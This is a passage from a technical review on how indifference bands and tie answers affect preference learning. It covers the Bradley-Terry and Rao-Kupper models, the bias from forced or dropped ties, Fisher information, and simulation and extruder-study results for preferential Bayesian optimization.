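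Alice's simulated answers never conflict with her threshold. A real evaluator's answers can, and then no function satisfies every constraint and the posterior does not exist. Bemporad and Piga (2019), in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, avoid this by letting the fit break constraints at a cost. Their utility proxy û is a weighted sum of radial basis functions, which are usually smooth bumps, one centred on each option tried so far. Written for a utility that the evaluator wants to be high, their constraints are:

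x better than y: û(x) − û(y) ≥ t − ε

x as good as y: |û(x) − û(y)| ≤ t + ε

The tolerance t plays the same role as γ, and each answer has its own slack ε, which is zero if the fit is consistent with that answer. The algorithm finds the weights that minimize the total slack plus a penalty on large weights. This is a standard optimization problem with a single solution, and solving it is much faster than approximating a posterior.

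The user chooses t rather than estimating it from the data. Bemporad and Piga use one sixth in an illustration with six options. Without the penalty on large weights, doubling t doubles all the weights and slacks, so t only sets the scale and the order of the options stays the same. The penalty has its own scale, so including it makes t affect the shape of the fitted function too.

The method chooses the width of the bumps by leaving out one answer at a time and checking whether the fit to the others predicts it. This check counts the prediction as a tie only if the two estimated utilities are exactly equal. That almost never happens, so a left-out tie almost always counts as an error, whatever the width. Counting differences smaller than t as ties would fix this.

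*C-GLISp* (2021), which extends the method to problems with unknown constraints on the settings, notes that slack may come either from inconsistent answers or from bumps too inflexible to follow the evaluator's utility. *GLISp-r* (2022) added guarantees that the search converges. Neither the original method nor these extensions produce a probability that an evaluator will answer "same".

### When γ has no best value

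Restoring the noise makes contradictory answers possible but creates a different problem for consistent ones. Suppose we fit the three answers about A, B and C by maximum likelihood, with σ fixed at 0.04 and no prior. The table shows the utilities and threshold used earlier, then the same values multiplied by 3, 10 and 30.

| Utilities of A, B, C | γ | A same as B | C better than A | All three answers |
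|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.03, 0.06 | 0.04 | 46% | 64% | 14% |
| 0, 0.09, 0.18 | 0.12 | 70% | 86% | 42% |
| 0, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.4 | 96% | 99.98% | 92% |
| 0, 0.9, 1.8 | 1.2 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

B and C tie with the same probability as A and B, so the last column is the third column squared, times the fourth. This probability rises towards 1 but never reaches it. As the utilities and γ grow, the noise matters less and the model approaches Luce's rule, which fits these answers perfectly. The same happens with any set of answers that Luce's rule can fit without a utility difference falling exactly on the edge of the band. Fixing σ sets the unit but does not stop the utilities from growing.

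A similar problem is well known in the Bradley-Terry model. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, discuss a 1957 condition that finite estimates exist only if the options cannot be split into two groups such that one group won every comparison with the other. They note that when a fitting program reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that some estimates do not exist. Davidson's model also has no finite estimates for the answers about A, B and C, because ν grows without limit in place of γ. For models with three possible answers, Gyarmati, Mihálykó and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for the strengths and the boundaries of the "equal" answer to have unique estimates. Earlier work gave only sufficient conditions.

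A prior on the utilities stops the growth by making very large differences improbable, but it also largely determines γ. Suppose A, B and C are too far apart for their utilities to be correlated, and the prior standard deviation of each utility is much larger than the noise. Averaged over the prior, the three answers are most probable when γ is about 1.5 times that standard deviation. For the same answers, a standard deviation of 1 therefore gives a γ of about 1.5, while √10, the value Erarslan and colleagues use, gives about 4.9.

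Learning the prior variance from these answers would not help much. With a large variance, the answers have a probability of at most 3.8% for any γ. If all three options are equally good and noise alone produces the answers, their probability is highest when the tie rate is two thirds, at 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/6, or 7.4%. These three answers are therefore no evidence that the utilities are widely spread. More answers help, especially when the evaluator occasionally contradicts themselves, because contradictions show how large the noise is compared with the gaps in utility.

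### Estimating γ from a handful of ties

Even with a sensible prior, the number of ties limits how precisely we can estimate the band. When the band is narrow, the expected share of ties is roughly proportional to γ. If an operator gives 3 ties in 29 answers, the observed rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 27%. So even if we knew how the utilities were spread, γ could be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to more than two and a half times it. The three extruder operators' learned values of γ could easily differ by chance.

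If the evaluator never answers "same", the estimate of γ is zero, because a narrower band makes every preference more probable, whichever utility function is correct. For example, if σ = 0.04 and the evaluator prefers the better option in all ten comparisons between options 0.08 apart, the joint probability of those answers is 44% with no band and 6% with γ = 0.04. A narrower band also makes the answers more probable after averaging over the prior on the utilities, so that prior does not keep the estimate above zero. In Davidson's model, the estimate of ν is also zero when there are no ties because, as Butler and Whelan explain, maximum likelihood makes the expected number of ties equal the observed number.

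A run without ties is weak evidence that the evaluator has no band. Erarslan and colleagues began each session with 15 batches from a fixed design, which gives 14 answers. If each answer has a 10% chance of being a tie, there is a 23% chance of seeing no ties. The session would then enter the next stage with an estimated γ of zero, and the model would treat the evaluator as able to notice any difference. If every answer is a tie, the likelihood rises as γ grows, so no finite value is best.

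A prior on γ itself would guard against both failures. It could come from earlier sessions with other operators, although three operators are too few to show how much thresholds vary between people.

### What passively collected pairs can reveal

Some sets of pairs cannot identify the utility function, no matter how many answers evaluators give. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study this for linear utilities, where an option's utility is a weighted sum of its known features. The evaluator's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Evaluators cannot report a tie, so they pick at random when two options are equal.

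Predicting answers to new pairs and recovering the weights are separate goals. Without noise, an algorithm can learn to predict from pairs it did not choose, and the number of answers it needs grows only in proportion to the number of features. Recovering the weights, however, can be impossible. In one counterexample, the second option in every pair is better on every feature. The evaluator always picks it, whatever the weights, so the answers contain no information about them. An algorithm could predict the answers to more pairs of this kind perfectly without learning how the evaluator trades one feature against another.

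Noise can make the weights easier to recover. Suppose the second option is better by 0.04 on one feature and by 0.08 on another. The utility difference is 0.04 if the evaluator cares only about the first feature and 0.08 if they care only about the second. A noiseless evaluator always picks the second option in both cases. With σ = 0.04 in Thurstone's model, the evaluator picks it 76% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second, so repeated answers distinguish the two. Ge and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood recovers the weights if the form of the noise is known and suitable and the pairs vary enough in every direction. The error then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers. This relies heavily on the noise model, because the weights are inferred from exactly how often the evaluator picks the worse option.

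The example from Ge and colleagues suggests that ties could help in the same way, although they do not consider an indifference band. An evaluator with γ = 0.06 and no noise would answer "same" if they cared only about the first feature and "better" if they cared only about the second. If γ is unknown, a second pair with the two improvements swapped would show which feature matters more, as long as the evaluator notices the difference in only one of the two pairs.

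Noise makes prediction harder when the two options in a pair are very close in utility. With σ = 0.04 and a utility difference of 0.01, the evaluator picks the better option 57% of the time, and it takes about 200 answers to distinguish that reliably from guessing. For a difference of 0.001, it takes about 20,000. Ge and colleagues use pairs like these to show that, under the usual noise models, no algorithm can efficiently learn to predict from every possible collection of pairs. They also prove that efficient learning is possible when the pairs are reasonably spread out.

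If the algorithm can choose the pairs, it can recover the weights with or without noise. Without noise, each question rules out a large part of the remaining possibilities, so halving the permitted error takes about one more question per feature. With noise, the algorithm asks each question many times and takes the majority answer. This assumes that repeated answers are independent, which is doubtful if the person remembers their earlier answers.

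The extruder study used both kinds of data. The first 15 settings came from a design that spreads them across the range of each control, regardless of the operator's answers, and the algorithm chose most of the other 15 based on those answers. The study's utility function is far more flexible than a linear one, so where the pairs contain little information, the shape of the fitted function comes mostly from the prior.

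## What happens to the learned utility when ties are forced, dropped or split?

Estimating a band requires answers of "same", and many datasets contain none. Some questionnaires force the evaluator to choose. Others record ties, but the analyst drops them before fitting or counts each one as half a win for each option. In all these cases, the analyst usually then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which has no band. To separate the resulting bias from sampling error, we assume for now that every pair in the data has unlimited answers, so the observed shares equal the true probabilities.

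### Forced answers and the shrinkage theorem

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, consider evaluators who follow the Rao-Kupper model but have no tie option. They assume that an evaluator who would have answered "same" picks either option with equal probability, as if by flipping a coin. The share of answers in favour of x is then:

P(x chosen) = P(x better) + ½ P(same)

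At Δ = 1 and θ = 3, this is 0.475 + 0.208 = 0.683. The Bradley-Terry model takes the log-odds as the utility difference, which gives log(0.683/0.317) = 0.77. The true difference is 1, so the fit underestimates it by almost a quarter.

For the general case, write s for exp(Δ). Inserting the Rao-Kupper formulas and simplifying gives the odds:

P(x chosen) / P(y chosen) = s × (1 + θ² + 2θs) / (2θ + (1 + θ²)s)

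Taking logarithms gives the learned difference, Δ̂:

Δ̂ = Δ + log( (1 + θ² + 2θs) / (2θ + (1 + θ²)s) )

The second term is the bias, which is zero if θ = 1 or if the options have equal utility. If x is better, s is greater than 1 and the denominator exceeds the numerator by (θ − 1)²(s − 1), so the bias is negative. As Δ grows, the fraction falls towards 2θ/(1 + θ²). The size of the bias therefore never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 for θ = 3.

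Deciding ties by coin flip shrinks the learned difference between options that are far apart, because the worse option wins slightly more often. At Δ = 4, an evaluator with no band would pick the worse option 1.8% of the time. With θ = 3 and coin flips, that rises to 2.9%, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives a difference of 3.51 instead of 4. When options are nearly equal, coin flips multiply the difference by 1 − r², where r is the rate at which equal options tie. This factor is 0.75 when r is a half and 0.96 when r is a fifth, so a narrow band has little effect.

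Liu and colleagues checked the direction of the effect in a simulation. They generated a random utility function, labelled pairs with the Rao-Kupper model, and trained the same neural network twice, once with the ties kept and once with coin flips replacing the ties and a Bradley-Terry model. The average error in utility differences was larger with coin flips, by 0.021 at θ = 2, 0.024 at θ = 5 and 0.035 at θ = 10. These gaps are far below the theoretical limits of 0.22, 0.96 and 1.62, which the error approaches only for options that are far apart in utility.

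If θ is known, the bias is easy to undo after fitting, because each Δ̂ corresponds to exactly one Δ. For example, a fitted 0.77 converts back to 1. Liu and colleagues instead put a correction into the training loss. The forced answers match the shrunken difference, so the model's difference should be shrunk before it enters the loss. Their algorithm enlarges it, because it subtracts a bias term that is negative for the better option. With unlimited data, training would then stop when the enlarged difference equals 0.77, which happens at a model difference of 0.58, so the true difference of 1 is shrunk twice. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report gains from the algorithm on language models.

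### Dropped ties, split ties and the choice of model

Dropping ties has the opposite effect in the Rao-Kupper model. The closest calls disappear, and the remaining answers look more decisive than the evaluator really is. The learned difference becomes:

Δ̂ = Δ + log( (1 + θs) / (θ + s) )

The bias is now positive and can reach log θ, or 1.10 for θ = 3. Small differences grow by a factor of 1 + r. The table compares the two practices at θ = 3.

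| True Δ | Learned after coin flips | Learned after dropping ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 3.51 | 5.05 |

With unlimited answers, counting a tie as half a win for each option gives the same learned utilities as deciding it by coin flip, because a coin flip also gives each option half a win on average. Splitting ties is an old practice. Fechner suggested counting undecided answers as half right and half wrong, according to García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*. Butler and Whelan note that splitting violates the model's assumption that every comparison has one of two results, but that it can work well for estimating strengths, as opposed to probabilities.

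In Davidson's model, dropping ties does no harm. His first requirement was that the odds among stated preferences equal exp(Δ), so a true difference of 1 comes out as exactly 1. Coin flips do more damage than before. At ν = 1, a tie is equivalent to a disagreement between two independent Bradley-Terry judgements, each based on Δ/2, so flipping a coin amounts to reporting one of the two at random. In symbols, if a = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/2)), then P(x better) = a² and P(same) = 2a(1 − a), so:

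P(x chosen) = a² + a(1 − a) = a

The log-odds of a are Δ/2, so the fit halves every difference. For other positive values of ν, the learned difference between widely separated options approaches Δ/2 − log ν, so the loss keeps growing with Δ. Liu and colleagues' bound therefore holds under the Rao-Kupper model but not for ties in general.

The size of the bias depends on which model is correct, even when both predict nearly the same answers. As shown earlier, a difference of 1 in the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3 is hard to tell from a difference of 1.47 in Davidson's model with ν = 1. Dropping the ties gives 1.47 in both cases, which is too high under the first model and correct under the second. This hardly matters to anyone who only needs a ranking, since halving or doubling every utility preserves the order. It becomes a problem when some differences shrink by a larger proportion than others.

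### When the inferred best option changes

When ties are settled by coin flip, the better option in any directly compared pair still wins more than half the time. It also stays ahead when ties are dropped. But a dataset rarely contains every pair, and the fit has to estimate the utility difference for a missing pair by adding up the differences along a chain of pairs that were compared.

Suppose the evaluator follows the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3. Option A has a utility of 0, B has 1.025, C has 2.00 and D, the best option, has 2.05. The evaluator compares A with C, A with B, and B with D.

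| Option | Route from A | True utility | Learned after coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | one step of 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.61 |
| D | two steps of 1.025 | 2.05 | 1.58 |

The fitted utility ranks C highest. Small differences lose proportionally more than large ones, so two short steps lose more in total than one long step. Collecting more answers to the same three questions would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong choice.

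The regret here is only 0.05, but it can be larger. If C is 4 above A in a single step and D is at the end of a long chain of tiny steps, D has to be more than 4.68 above A to rank above C. Dropping ties favours chains instead. With C back at 2.00, any option more than about 1.90 above A in two equal steps would rank above C.

Chains of comparisons are common when people evaluate options in sequence. In the extruder study, the evidence about how two distant batches compared came through comparisons involving all the batches between them, although the Gaussian process prior also links similar settings.

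The danger disappears if evaluators compare every pair equally often and the analyst uses coin flips or splitting. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, with equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same as the ranking by total wins. A better option is more likely than a worse one to beat any given rival, even after coin flips, so its total is higher too. Dropping ties removes this guarantee because close pairs lose more answers than distant ones, so the numbers of comparisons are no longer equal.

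### What the Bradley-Terry model recovers when it is wrong

With only three comparisons among four options, the fit could match every observed probability exactly. It cannot do so once the comparisons form a loop. For example, when θ = 3 and ties are settled by coin flips, the learned differences for two steps of 1 in true utility add up to 1.54, but comparing the two end options directly, which are 2 apart, gives 1.61. No set of utilities produces both. The formula from Liu and colleagues gives the learned difference for each pair separately, so it is exact only where the pairs form no loops, such as when each question in a dataset comes with a single pair of replies.

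*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes what a Bradley-Terry model learns when it cannot represent the answers exactly. The model can represent them only if each option can be given a positive strength so that the odds in every compared pair equal the ratio of the two strengths. One way to guarantee this is to draw winners from one source and losers independently from another, but people's answers may not meet the condition. When no suitable strengths exist, the fit minimizes the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and fitted probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

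The learned utility therefore depends on which pairs evaluators compare, even with unlimited answers for each pair. If the example also included a direct comparison of C and D, with coin flips deciding ties, that comparison would put D ahead by 0.04, while the route through A and B puts C ahead by 0.04. With as many answers as each of the other pairs, the direct comparison has about four times the weight of the three-link route, and D wins by about 0.02. With less than about a quarter as many, C still wins. A few well-chosen comparisons between the leading options can correct the recommendation without any change to the model.

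Pukdee and colleagues also state that, to get an order right, the error in a learned difference must be smaller than the true difference. Coin flips always meet this condition for directly compared pairs in a chain, because they remove only part of the true difference. The condition fails for C and D in the original example, where the true difference is 0.05 and the error is 0.09.

One remedy is to stop assuming that the curve is logistic. When evaluators flip a coin between options they cannot tell apart, the chance that an option wins still depends only on Δ and rises with it, but the curve is flatter near zero. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) estimates the curve from the data and requires only that it never fall. The fitted curve can be flat at 50%, so options with different fitted utilities can still be tied. The paper therefore recommends ranking options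 by their fitted chance of winning, summed over all rivals, instead of by utility. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) also avoids assuming a known curve when training language models. A wrong curve can cause problems even without ties. In the control tasks of *Sign-SZPO* (2025), it pulled the learned reward away from the true one and changed the behaviour that the algorithm learned.

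Shrinking the differences between utilities also makes their order harder to learn, even when the order itself doesn't change. Pukdee and colleagues trained small neural networks on simulated comparisons of 16 items. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, raised ordinal accuracy, mostly when there were few comparisons. When they multiplied all the scores by a small constant, accuracy stayed poor whichever pairs they sampled. Breaking ties by coin flip under Davidson's model with ν = 1 has a similar effect, since it halves every utility while the answers stay as noisy as they would be under the Bradley-Terry model.

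### How much information each practice loses

When the number of answers is limited, it matters how precisely each one locates Δ, and the standard measure of this is Fisher information. For one comparison, it is the sum over the possible answers of the squared rate at which each answer's probability changes with Δ, divided by that probability. The inverse of the total across all the answers collected is roughly the variance of a good estimate of Δ. Here the unit is one over the variance of the perceived difference, so an evaluator who could report that difference as an exact number would provide 1 unit per comparison.

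Take Thurstone's model with a band and γ = σ. For two equal options, "better" and "worse" each have a probability of 24%. If Δ rises slightly, measured in standard deviations of the perceived difference, the first probability rises at a rate of 0.311 and the second falls at the same rate. The probability of "same" is at its peak and does not change. Three versions of the questionnaire then give:

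Three-way answer: 2 × 0.311² / 0.240 = 0.81

Forced answer that follows the faint perception: 2 × 0.399² / 0.5 = 0.64

Forced answer with coin flips: 2 × 0.311² / 0.5 = 0.39

In the second line, the evaluator names whichever option seems better, even when the difference is far inside the band. This is Thurstone's original model, and its curve is steeper at zero. In the third, the coin flips add wins and losses unrelated to Δ. An analyst would need about 126 answers of the second kind, or 209 coin-flip answers, to match 100 three-way answers.

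If ties are recorded, we can also calculate what remains after dropping or splitting them. The second column of the next table shows the same calculation for options one σ apart.

| Treatment of ties | Information at Δ = 0 | Information at Δ = σ |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as a third answer | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Split into half-wins | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Dropped | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Forced, following the faint perception | 0.64 | 0.53 |
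| Forced, coin flip | 0.39 | 0.36 |

These figures assume that the analyst knows γ and σ and uses the correct curve for each kind of data, so they measure the information lost and leave out the bias from fitting Bradley-Terry. Splitting ties loses almost no information, while breaking them by coin flip loses about half, although both lead to the same utilities with unlimited data. An analyst who has recorded ties should therefore never break them at random. But after splitting, a standard Bradley-Terry program will overstate the standard error for close pairs by a factor of about 1.4, because half-wins vary less than wins and losses.

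When two options have exactly equal utility, dropping ties loses no information, since a tie there favours neither option. At Δ = σ, it loses about a third of the information, because a tie is also evidence that the options are close. According to Chen and colleagues, Rao and Kupper argued in 1967 that a model with no room for ties wastes some of the information in "no preference" answers.

A forced choice is sometimes better than a tie option. If the band is so wide that equal options tie more than about 78% of the time, then near equality a forced answer that follows the evaluator's faint perception is more informative than a three-way answer. *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, from food science, gives standard errors and exact power calculations for planning tests with a "no-difference" answer under the Thurstone model.

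### Do people flip coins?

The case against forced choice depends heavily on what undecided evaluators do. If a judge in the Rao-Kupper model has no tie option and reports the direction of the perceived difference, the threshold has no effect. The answers then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the fit correctly recovers Δ = 1. The shrinkage theorem applies only to the extent that undecided evaluators guess.

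Experiments on this question date back to at least 1885, when Peirce and Jastrow, in *On Small Differences in Sensation*, tested whether differences below Fechner's threshold were imperceptible. A modified postal scale pressed on the subject's finger while an operator either added a small weight and then removed it, or removed it and then added it back. Shuffled playing cards determined the order. The subject had to say which had happened and rate their confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant it seemed "nonsensical to answer at all".

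If these answers had been random guesses, half would have been wrong. Peirce gave 706 answers with a confidence of 0 and got 270 wrong, or 38%. Jastrow got 340 of 1,123 wrong (30%), and 522 of 1,560 (33%) in a later series with smaller weights. For comparison, at Δ = 1 and θ = 3, undecided answers that follow the faint perception are right 62% of the time, which happens to match Peirce's rate. *The Psychophysics of Movement* advises experimenters not to accept "doubtful" as an answer, because observers tend to be right more often than wrong even with little or no confidence.

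One weakness of the experiment is that Peirce and Jastrow were its two subjects. Another is that each set of 50 trials contained 25 of each order. They admit that Jastrow had unconsciously begun to keep count and answer accordingly, which would raise his score even if he perceived no difference. This weakens his results more than Peirce's.

Later work points the same way with far more data. Sanford and Halberda (2023), in *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law*, describe their earlier finding that people briefly shown 50 and 51 dots pick the larger group 51.3% of the time. Earlier studies had put the limit of discrimination at a ratio of about 8 to 9. They find no evidence of a threshold in behaviour, which they distinguish from a possible threshold in conscious experience. An evaluator could therefore have a real indifference band when allowed to answer "same" and still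 do better than chance inside it when forced to choose. The advantage can be so small that it makes practically no difference, since it takes about 5,700 answers to distinguish 51.3% from 50% at the usual 95% level.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana model undecided observers as guessing, and these guesses may favour whichever option came first. With θ = 3 and two equal options, someone who always picks the first when undecided will choose it 75% of the time. If the questionnaire always shows the same option first, the fit gives that option a spurious lead of 1.10 in utility. Showing each pair in both orders equally often averages out this bias and leaves the same shrinkage as fair coin flips.

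They also ran 2,000 simulated experiments, with 40 trials at each of 11 stimulus levels in both orders, and estimated the observers' parameters more accurately from three-way answers than from forced ones. The simulated observers guessed when undecided because the model required it, so this result supports a tie option if people guess but isn't evidence that they do. The paper shows that a model in which observers are never undecided and a model in which they are undecided and guess with a bias can fit forced answers almost equally well, so those answers alone can hardly settle whether people guess.

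For weights and dots, the evidence favours a faint perception over pure guessing, and the loss from forcing a choice is probably closer to the 0.64 line than to the 0.39 line. Preferences may be different, because two weights differ in one respect, while an extruder operator comparing batches with different faults may have no faint overall impression to follow. Preferences have no right answer to check against, but an experimenter could offer a tie option, force a choice after every tie, and repeat the same pairs later. If evaluators repeated their forced choices more than half the time, which is the rate expected from coin flips, and the order of presentation did not explain it, the forced answers would contain information about the utility function.

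## How much worse is the final solution when the band is ignored?

Random answers about options that evaluators can't tell apart shrink the learned utility differences, even with unlimited answers, and occasionally change which option comes out best. An extruder operator only has time for about 30 batches, so sampling error adds to that bias. Erarslan and colleagues measured the combined effect in simulations by running the same algorithm twice, once with γ learned from the answers and once with γ fixed at zero.

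### The same algorithm with and without a band

Erarslan and colleagues used seven standard test functions with two inputs, each scaled to take values from 0 to 1. Each function served as the true utility of a simulated evaluator. Branin, Six-hump and Bohachevsky are fairly smooth, and they consider these three the most typical of human preferences. The other four are more jagged.

At each of 30 steps, the algorithm chose one new option, and the simulated evaluator compared it only with the previous one, because on the extruder older batches have already gone cold. Each method ran 30 times on each function, and all methods started from the same initial options.

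With a true γ of 0.04, the averages after 30 steps were:

| Function | Expected ties | Regret, γ = 0 | Regret, γ learned | Ordinal accuracy, γ = 0 | Ordinal accuracy, γ learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 21% | 0.031 | 0.020 | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| Six-hump | 34% | 0.014 | 0.009 | 78.1% | 84.3% |
| Bohachevsky | 11% | 0.004 | 0.001 | 91.7% | 98.8% |
| Levy13 | 17% | 0.029 | 0.011 | 81.9% | 87.4% |
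| Bukin6 | 10% | 0.155 | 0.115 | 91.5% | 97.0% |
| Cross-Tray | 20% | 0.177 | 0.150 | 64.1% | 68.3% |
| Ackley | 21% | 0.163 | 0.093 | 79.9% | 88.7% |

Learning the band lowered the average regret on every function, by between 15% (Cross-Tray) and 75% (Bohachevsky). On the smooth functions, these reductions are small in absolute terms. On Branin, the recommended option fell short of the best one by 3.1% of the utility range when the band was ignored and by 2.0% when it was learned, and both shortfalls are smaller than the evaluator's threshold. On Ackley the improvement was 7% of the range, which is more likely to matter to a user.

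The runs were matched, so Erarslan and colleagues could use paired tests. The learned band had significantly lower regret on six of the seven functions. On the seventh, Cross-Tray, its average advantage was 0.026, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.014 to 0.070. Four of the six significant results have p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, and only Branin and Ackley would stay significant after a standard correction for testing seven functions. Still, the band had lower average regret on all seven, and if it made no difference, all seven average differences would have the same sign less than 2% of the time.

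The evidence on ordinal accuracy is stronger. The gains range from 4 to 9 percentage points, and every p-value is below 0.0001 except on Cross-Tray, where it is 0.16. Someone who wants to predict an evaluator's preferences can therefore be more confident of a benefit than someone who only wants the best settings.

### Wider bands and rival methods

Erarslan and colleagues also compared their algorithm with two existing methods that have no band. The first, EUBO, picks the comparison whose better option has the highest expected utility, so it concentrates on options that already look promising. It can normally choose both options, but here it had to compare each new option with the previous one.

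The second is POP-BO, from *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It keeps a set of utility functions that are plausible given the answers and chooses new options optimistically from that set. Its developers tuned it using the true function values, which are unavailable with a real evaluator. Erarslan and colleagues could not find a stable way to tune it from preferences, so they kept the published settings and reported results for only four functions. Learning the band gave significantly lower regret than POP-BO on all four at γ = 0.04.

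Increasing the true γ to 0.1 raised the share of ties to between 25% and 54%. The table gives the average regret:

| Function | Expected ties | γ = 0 | γ learned | EUBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 43% | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.044 |
| Six-hump | 54% | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| Bohachevsky | 25% | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Levy13 | 39% | 0.056 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| Bukin6 | 25% | 0.266 | 0.184 | 0.182 |
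| Cross-Tray | 47% | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.198 |
| Ackley | 48% | 0.238 | 0.122 | 0.157 |

On every function, the gap between the two versions of the algorithm is wider here than at γ = 0.04, mostly because the version without a band got worse. With a learned band, regret rose clearly only on Bukin6 and Ackley.

On all seven functions at γ = 0.1, the version without a band also had higher regret than EUBO, although it ordered more pairs correctly. It explores more widely than EUBO, so it learns more about mediocre options and less about the best ones. Without a band, a user who wanted only a good final option would have done better with EUBO.

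EUBO also sometimes matches or beats the learned band. It had the lowest regret when evaluators never tied. In simulations that set γ separately for each function to give 15% ties, EUBO's regret was 0.018 on Branin and 0.006 on Six-hump, compared with 0.020 and 0.008 for the learned band. At γ = 0.1, EUBO's regret on Bukin6 was lower by 0.002. The differences on Branin and Bukin6 are well within the variation between runs, but the difference on Six-hump is about two standard errors.

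Erarslan and colleagues write that modelling the band becomes critical at a γ of about 0.02, which corresponds to 11% ties on Branin. Their result for Branin at 15% ties does not support such a low threshold, at least compared with EUBO. At 30% ties, learning the band gave the lowest regret on all seven functions.

They also measured how often each model correctly predicted the answer to a random pair, counting "same" as a possible answer. At γ = 0.04 on Branin, the learned band scored 77.9% and the version without a band 71.3%. This measure favours the learned band, because a model without one never predicts a tie. Even so, POP-BO scored 60.0% on Cross-Tray and the learned band 56.6%.

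The largest lead over EUBO came from a function with 12 inputs, Alpine1, at γ = 0.04:

| Steps | Regret, γ learned | Regret, EUBO |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.158 | 0.262 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.251 |
| 75 | 0.047 | 0.236 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.214 |

Regret fell by 86% between steps 30 and 100 with the learned band, but by only 18% with EUBO. We can't tell how much of this difference comes from the band, because the results don't include the version with γ fixed at zero. The two methods also choose new options differently, and having to compare each new option with the previous one may worsen EUBO's results. In a separate experiment with 30 comparisons per session, letting the algorithm propose two new options each time gave lower regret than consecutive comparison on all seven two-input functions. On Branin, for example, regret was 0.009 rather than 0.014.

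### How much of the gap comes from the band itself?

The simulated evaluator suits the learned-band model unusually well because it answers according to the same three formulas that the algorithm fits, with one threshold for the whole utility scale. A person's threshold may change during a session or depend on which qualities differ between the options, and the model would then fit less well. Erarslan and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they varied the amount and type of noise, but their evaluators always had a fixed threshold.

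The methods also received different answers. When a perceived difference fell inside the band, the learned-band version received the answer "same", while the methods without a band received a random choice between the two options. Erarslan and colleagues say the random choice applied to "all baselines", which presumably includes the version with γ fixed at zero, since that model gives ties zero probability. The experiment therefore combines the effect of a wrong model with the effect of poorer data.

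The data get much poorer as the band widens. If the simulated evaluator's σ is 0.04, a γ of 0.1 is 2.5 times the noise. The table extends the earlier calculation of information per answer to that case:

| Type of answer, for equal options | γ = σ | γ = 2.5σ |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Forced, following the faint perception | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Forced, coin flip | 0.39 | 0.03 |

With the wider band, coin-flip answers about nearly equal options carry almost no information. A person who followed a faint perception of the difference would give answers with more than 20 times as much. The experiments with weights and dots suggest people often have such a perception, so the results at γ = 0.1 probably exaggerate the harm forced choices would do with real evaluators.

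A fairer test would give both versions the recorded ties. The version without a band could count each tie as half a win for each option, which loses almost no information. Any remaining gap would come from the model and from the algorithm's choice of new options, which also depends on γ. Erarslan and colleagues do not report this test. It would be especially useful to anyone whose software has no band, because counting ties this way is much easier than replacing the model.

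### The extruder study

Erarslan and colleagues then tried the learned-band version on real evaluators, at the Finnish food laboratory described earlier. Three operators, from a relative novice to an expert, looked for good settings to process a mixture of equal parts pea and hemp protein. They could vary the temperature from 110 to 160 degrees Celsius, the water feed from 250 to 450 millilitres an hour, and the screw speed from 200 to 900 revolutions per minute.

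A fourth operator had already made and frozen the first 15 batches. Each of the three operators reheated samples of these and compared them in sequence. They then made 15 more batches that the algorithm recommended and compared each with the one before. The algorithm chose the 25th and 30th batches because they had the highest estimated utility at the time, and the other 13 for the information they would provide.

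Operators could stop a run that seemed likely to block the machine, and the algorithm then treated the new settings as worse. Some of the answers were therefore predictions about a batch the operator never tasted.

The final settings differed between operators, one of whom strongly preferred a high water content. All three were satisfied with their final batch and thought it good enough for the next stage of research. They then tried between one and four other settings of their own and did not prefer any of them to the final batch.

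These results show that people can use the method on a real machine, but not that the band helped, because nobody repeated the sessions with γ fixed at zero or with another algorithm. The operators presumably also knew which batch the algorithm had recommended when they compared it with their own attempts. Erarslan and colleagues call the study a feasibility demonstration and explain that a controlled version would need too much machine time, material, cleaning and tasting.

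The band may have made little difference for the operators, who had only two to four ties each and learned thresholds of 0.02 to 0.05. Their tie rate was lower than the rate expected for five of the seven test functions at γ = 0.04. The simulations with 15% ties are closer to what the operators did. In those simulations, learning the band reduced regret from 0.026 to 0.020 on Branin, but only from 0.166 to 0.159 on Bukin6. This comparison is rough because the simulated tie rates are for random pairs, while the operators compared batches that the algorithm had mostly chosen.

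Erarslan and colleagues could partly check the effect of ignoring the band without any more extruding. They would refit each operator's answers with γ at zero, split the ties, and see whether the recommended settings change. Other researchers cannot do this because the answers are confidential.

### Evidence from other studies

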